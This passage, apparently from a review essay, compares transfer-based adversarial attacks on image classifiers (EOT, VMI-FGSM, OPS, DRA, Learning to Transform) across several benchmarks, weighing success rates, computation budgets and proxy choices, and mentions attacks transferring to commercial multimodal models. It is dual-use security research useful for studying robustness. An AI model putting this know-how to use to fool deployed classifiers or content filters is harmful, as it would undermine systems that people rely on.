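The line between input transformations and gradient attacks is blurry. VMI-FGSM, which Wang and colleagues class as a gradient attack, corrects the gradient with a term they write as

V(x) = E_{x′ near x} [ ∇L(f(x′), y) ] − ∇L(f(x), y)

The attack then follows ∇L(f(x), y) + V(x). V(x) subtracts the plain gradient, so the sum is the average gradient over random points near the image, which is what EOT computes when the transformation is random noise.

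Li and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from such averaging. For each of three attacks, VT (the technique behind VMI-FGSM), IR and TAIG, they built a simple baseline that used the same kinds of random changes and the same number of gradients but left out the attack's distinctive idea. Each baseline transferred better than the corresponding attack.

Gu and colleagues write optimisation-based transfer attacks in general as the EOT objective computed on a proxy. If every attack that fits this formula counts as EOT, EOT leads almost by definition, because only attacks that train a generator are excluded. The claim that EOT leads is more informative if it covers only attacks whose success comes mostly from their transformations.

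### Reinforcement learning in the benchmark

Wang and colleagues test only attacks that never query the target, so their benchmark includes none of the agents that choose pixels by querying it. Query attacks have their own benchmarks, such as *BlackboxBench* (2023), which allows up to 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks that use the target's scores and 100,000 for targeted ones.

Two methods in the benchmark have a link to reinforcement learning. One of them, SMER, is an ensemble attack that uses it to set the weights of its four proxies. In Wang and colleagues' results, SMER averages 51.7% on the nine targets outside the ensemble, compared with 52.2% for weighting the proxies equally, although they write that methods with adaptive weights beat equal weighting.

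The other is Learning to Transform, which Zhu and colleagues describe as based on reinforcement learning and Wang and colleagues describe as automatic augmentation. It does best in the targeted tests, where attacks ran for 300 steps. On the seven undefended targets, it produced the chosen label for 77.6% of images on average. The best attack designed for targeted use, a generator called M3D, reached 61.9%, while OPS reached only 23.7%. However, the learning may contribute little to this lead, since Zhu and colleagues' comparison with random choice did not isolate its effect.

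Learning to Transform produced the chosen label only 0% to 2.9% of the time on four of the five defences. OPS's reported success rates on the same four are 36% to 49%, which is odd because OPS did worse than Learning to Transform on every undefended target. The OPS figures may count any wrong answer as a success, instead of only the chosen label.

### Why the rankings move

Attacks rank differently across benchmarks. With ResNet-50 as the proxy and a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues found that VMI-FGSM did much better than MI-FGSM on a vision transformer (31.9% against 14.5%). With the same proxy and budget, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, found MI-FGSM slightly ahead on ViT-B/16 (6.2% against 5.3%). The exact cause is unclear, but the two studies used different images, and Wang and colleagues warn that newer ResNet weights behave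 differently from older ones.

Yu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on 18 models, including spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which process a small version of the image first and then zoom in if their confidence is low. They compared nine of the attacks using ResNet-50 as the proxy. An attack designed to work on shifted copies of the image was the worst of the nine against VGG-16, at 31.2%, but the best against one of the dynamic networks, at 23.7%, so a researcher who tested only convolutional networks would have missed its strength.

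In the same tests, no attack from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on more than 13.4% of images, and Yu and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated transfer. OPS has since reached 90.6% on a vision transformer in the 2026 benchmark, and *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.8% for OPS on ViT-B/16. Image selection explains only a little of the rise. Yu and colleagues used only images that their proxies, including ViT-B/16, classified correctly, but any images that the 2026 benchmark's vision transformer already misclassified can add little to OPS's score, because I-FGSM fools that model on just 7.5% of images.

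The choice of target model can also reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues compared generators with their own best combination of transformations and momentum, using ResNet-152 as the proxy. The best generator, GAPF, was slightly stronger against VGG-19, reducing its accuracy to 6.2%, compared with 7.1% for the combination. GAPF was far weaker against a vision transformer, which kept 85.8% accuracy, compared with 49.5% under the combination. The reversal is milder in the 2026 benchmark, where LTP beats OPS on convolutional networks but trails it by 16 points on transformers.

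Changing how the attacker computes the perturbation can reorder the proxies. Li and colleagues attacked nine networks from several versions of ResNet-50, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. They ran each attack with plain I-FGSM and then with their combination of transformations and momentum:

| Accuracy left on the nine targets (%) | Plain I-FGSM | With transformations and momentum |
|---|---|---|
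| Ordinary proxy | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| Adversarially trained proxy (RFA) | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Proxy fine-tuned with DRA | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| Proxies saved during further training (LGV) | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Proxies sampled by a Bayesian method (MBA) | 63.4 | 27.1 |

Lower figures mean a stronger attack. The adversarially trained proxy is the best of the five with plain steps, but it falls behind the ordinary proxy with expectation over transformation (EOT). This is a fairly direct test of combining EOT with a robust proxy, though it does not show whether the same result holds for slightly robust proxies or larger budgets. The strongest attack in the table averages over transformations and also draws on many versions of the proxy.

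This makes DRA's second place in the 2026 benchmark look less secure, although that benchmark allowed twice the perturbation budget and included defences among its targets. Djilani and colleagues used a budget of only 4/255, so their results are not directly comparable with either benchmark.

Preprocessing has a smaller effect. Many studies feed the perturbed image straight into the target model, whereas a deployed system usually resizes and crops it first. When Li and colleagues included those steps, the average accuracy of the targets under I-FGSM rose from 86.2% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving images in a standard format before testing them, because some studies test pixel values that such a format cannot store.

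The main complaint about published comparisons is that researchers often choose weak baselines. Several gradient attacks published after VMI-FGSM do worse than it, and several transformation attacks do worse than DEM, which uses five resized copies of the image. Some researchers also compare a new transformation attack only with gradient attacks, which are usually weaker than transformation attacks.

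But the comparison with VMI-FGSM is also flawed, because the attacks use different amounts of computation. According to Li and colleagues, VT, the variance tuning in VMI-FGSM, computes 20 gradients at every step. AI-FGTM, one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues criticise, computes one. It still does worse than MI-FGSM, which also computes one, but by a much smaller margin (36.3% against 38.3%). Wang and colleagues urge others to report how much computation an attack uses, but their own rankings hold only the number of steps equal. A single step of OPS computes 26 gradients at the default setting of Guo and colleagues and 901 at their largest.

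### Two hundred gradients, spent two ways

Suppose an attacker can run 200 gradient evaluations per image and change each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. They could use those evaluations for 200 plain I-FGSM steps of 0.08 levels each, or for ten steps of 1.6 levels, each following the average gradient of twenty transformed copies.

Plain steps are good for fooling the proxy because they follow its loss more closely as it curves, but averaging over views gives a better direction for fooling other models. The noisy gradient from the section on random defences, which averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 4, can illustrate this if the noise now comes from the choice of view and the average is the target's gradient. The plain attack uses only the unaltered view, so it moves a colour value in the useful direction about 60% of the time. Repeating the step does not help as long as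 the loss is roughly linear, because the same view gives the same error. Averaging twenty independent views gets the direction right 87% of the time.

If every colour value matters equally to the target, the gain is proportional to the share moved the right way minus the share moved the wrong way. This difference is 0.20 for the plain attack and 0.74 for the averaged one, nearly four times as much. The example somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging, because some of a proxy's quirks appear in every view and averaging doesn't remove them.

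Tao and colleagues used ResNet-50 to attack Inception-v3 and found that I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. They attribute this to the sign function, which keeps the steps the same size even near a peak of the loss, where smaller ones would be better. In the 2026 benchmark, BSR fooled Inception-v3 on 90.8% of images in ten steps. With twenty copies per step, as in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, it would have needed 200 gradients per image.

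In the table of proxies, both attacks on the ordinary proxy computed 100 gradients, one per step, but the targets' accuracy was 87.8% after the attack without transformations and 35.7% after the attack with them. The second attack used only one transformed view per step and averaged gradients across steps through momentum, so an attacker can get much of the benefit of transformations without extra copies at each step.

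Extra copies help, with diminishing returns. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that AITL's success rate against HGD rose from 50.4% with five copies to 60.5% with ten and 66.1% with fifteen. Extra steps can also help when the attack has other protection against overfitting. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the average success rate on six commercial models rose from 69.5% with 100 steps to 85.5% with 300, then stopped improving.

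Copies are also more practical than steps because a graphics processor can handle them in parallel, whereas steps have to run one after another. Memory limits how many copies can be processed at once. Guo and colleagues normally processed 32 images at a time but had to cut this to two for Learning to Transform.

### Do they lead the field?

The evidence for averaging over transformations is good. OPS has the highest overall score in the 2026 benchmark, and it needs no access to the target. Transformations also combine easily with other attacks. When Li and colleagues added them to attacks that change the loss or how gradients flow through the proxy, nearly all of them became stronger. The approach also works on current commercial models, where M-Attack-V2 succeeded with random crops.

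Some rival ideas contribute little once attacks also use transformations and momentum. NAA, which targets important internal features, was the best attack of this kind with plain I-FGSM, cutting the target models' average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%. With transformations and momentum added, average accuracy was 42.6% with NAA and 42.4% without it.

One objection is to the term "EOT", since the transformations that help most in these benchmarks have little to do with cameras. ODI is much closer to the original turtle because it pastes the image onto random 3D objects and renders them under random lighting, but it averaged 21.9% on undefended networks in the targeted tests, far behind Learning to Transform. OPS ranks first, but there is no measurement of how much computation it needs, and DRA matches it on the defences. An attacker who can retrain the proxy may therefore gain as much from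 doing so as from adding transformations, at least against robust targets.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is much weaker. SMER did no better than plain averaging, and it is unclear how much learning contributes to Learning to Transform. Query attacks belong in a separate comparison, and even there RIBA had only mixed results against Square Attack, which uses no learning.
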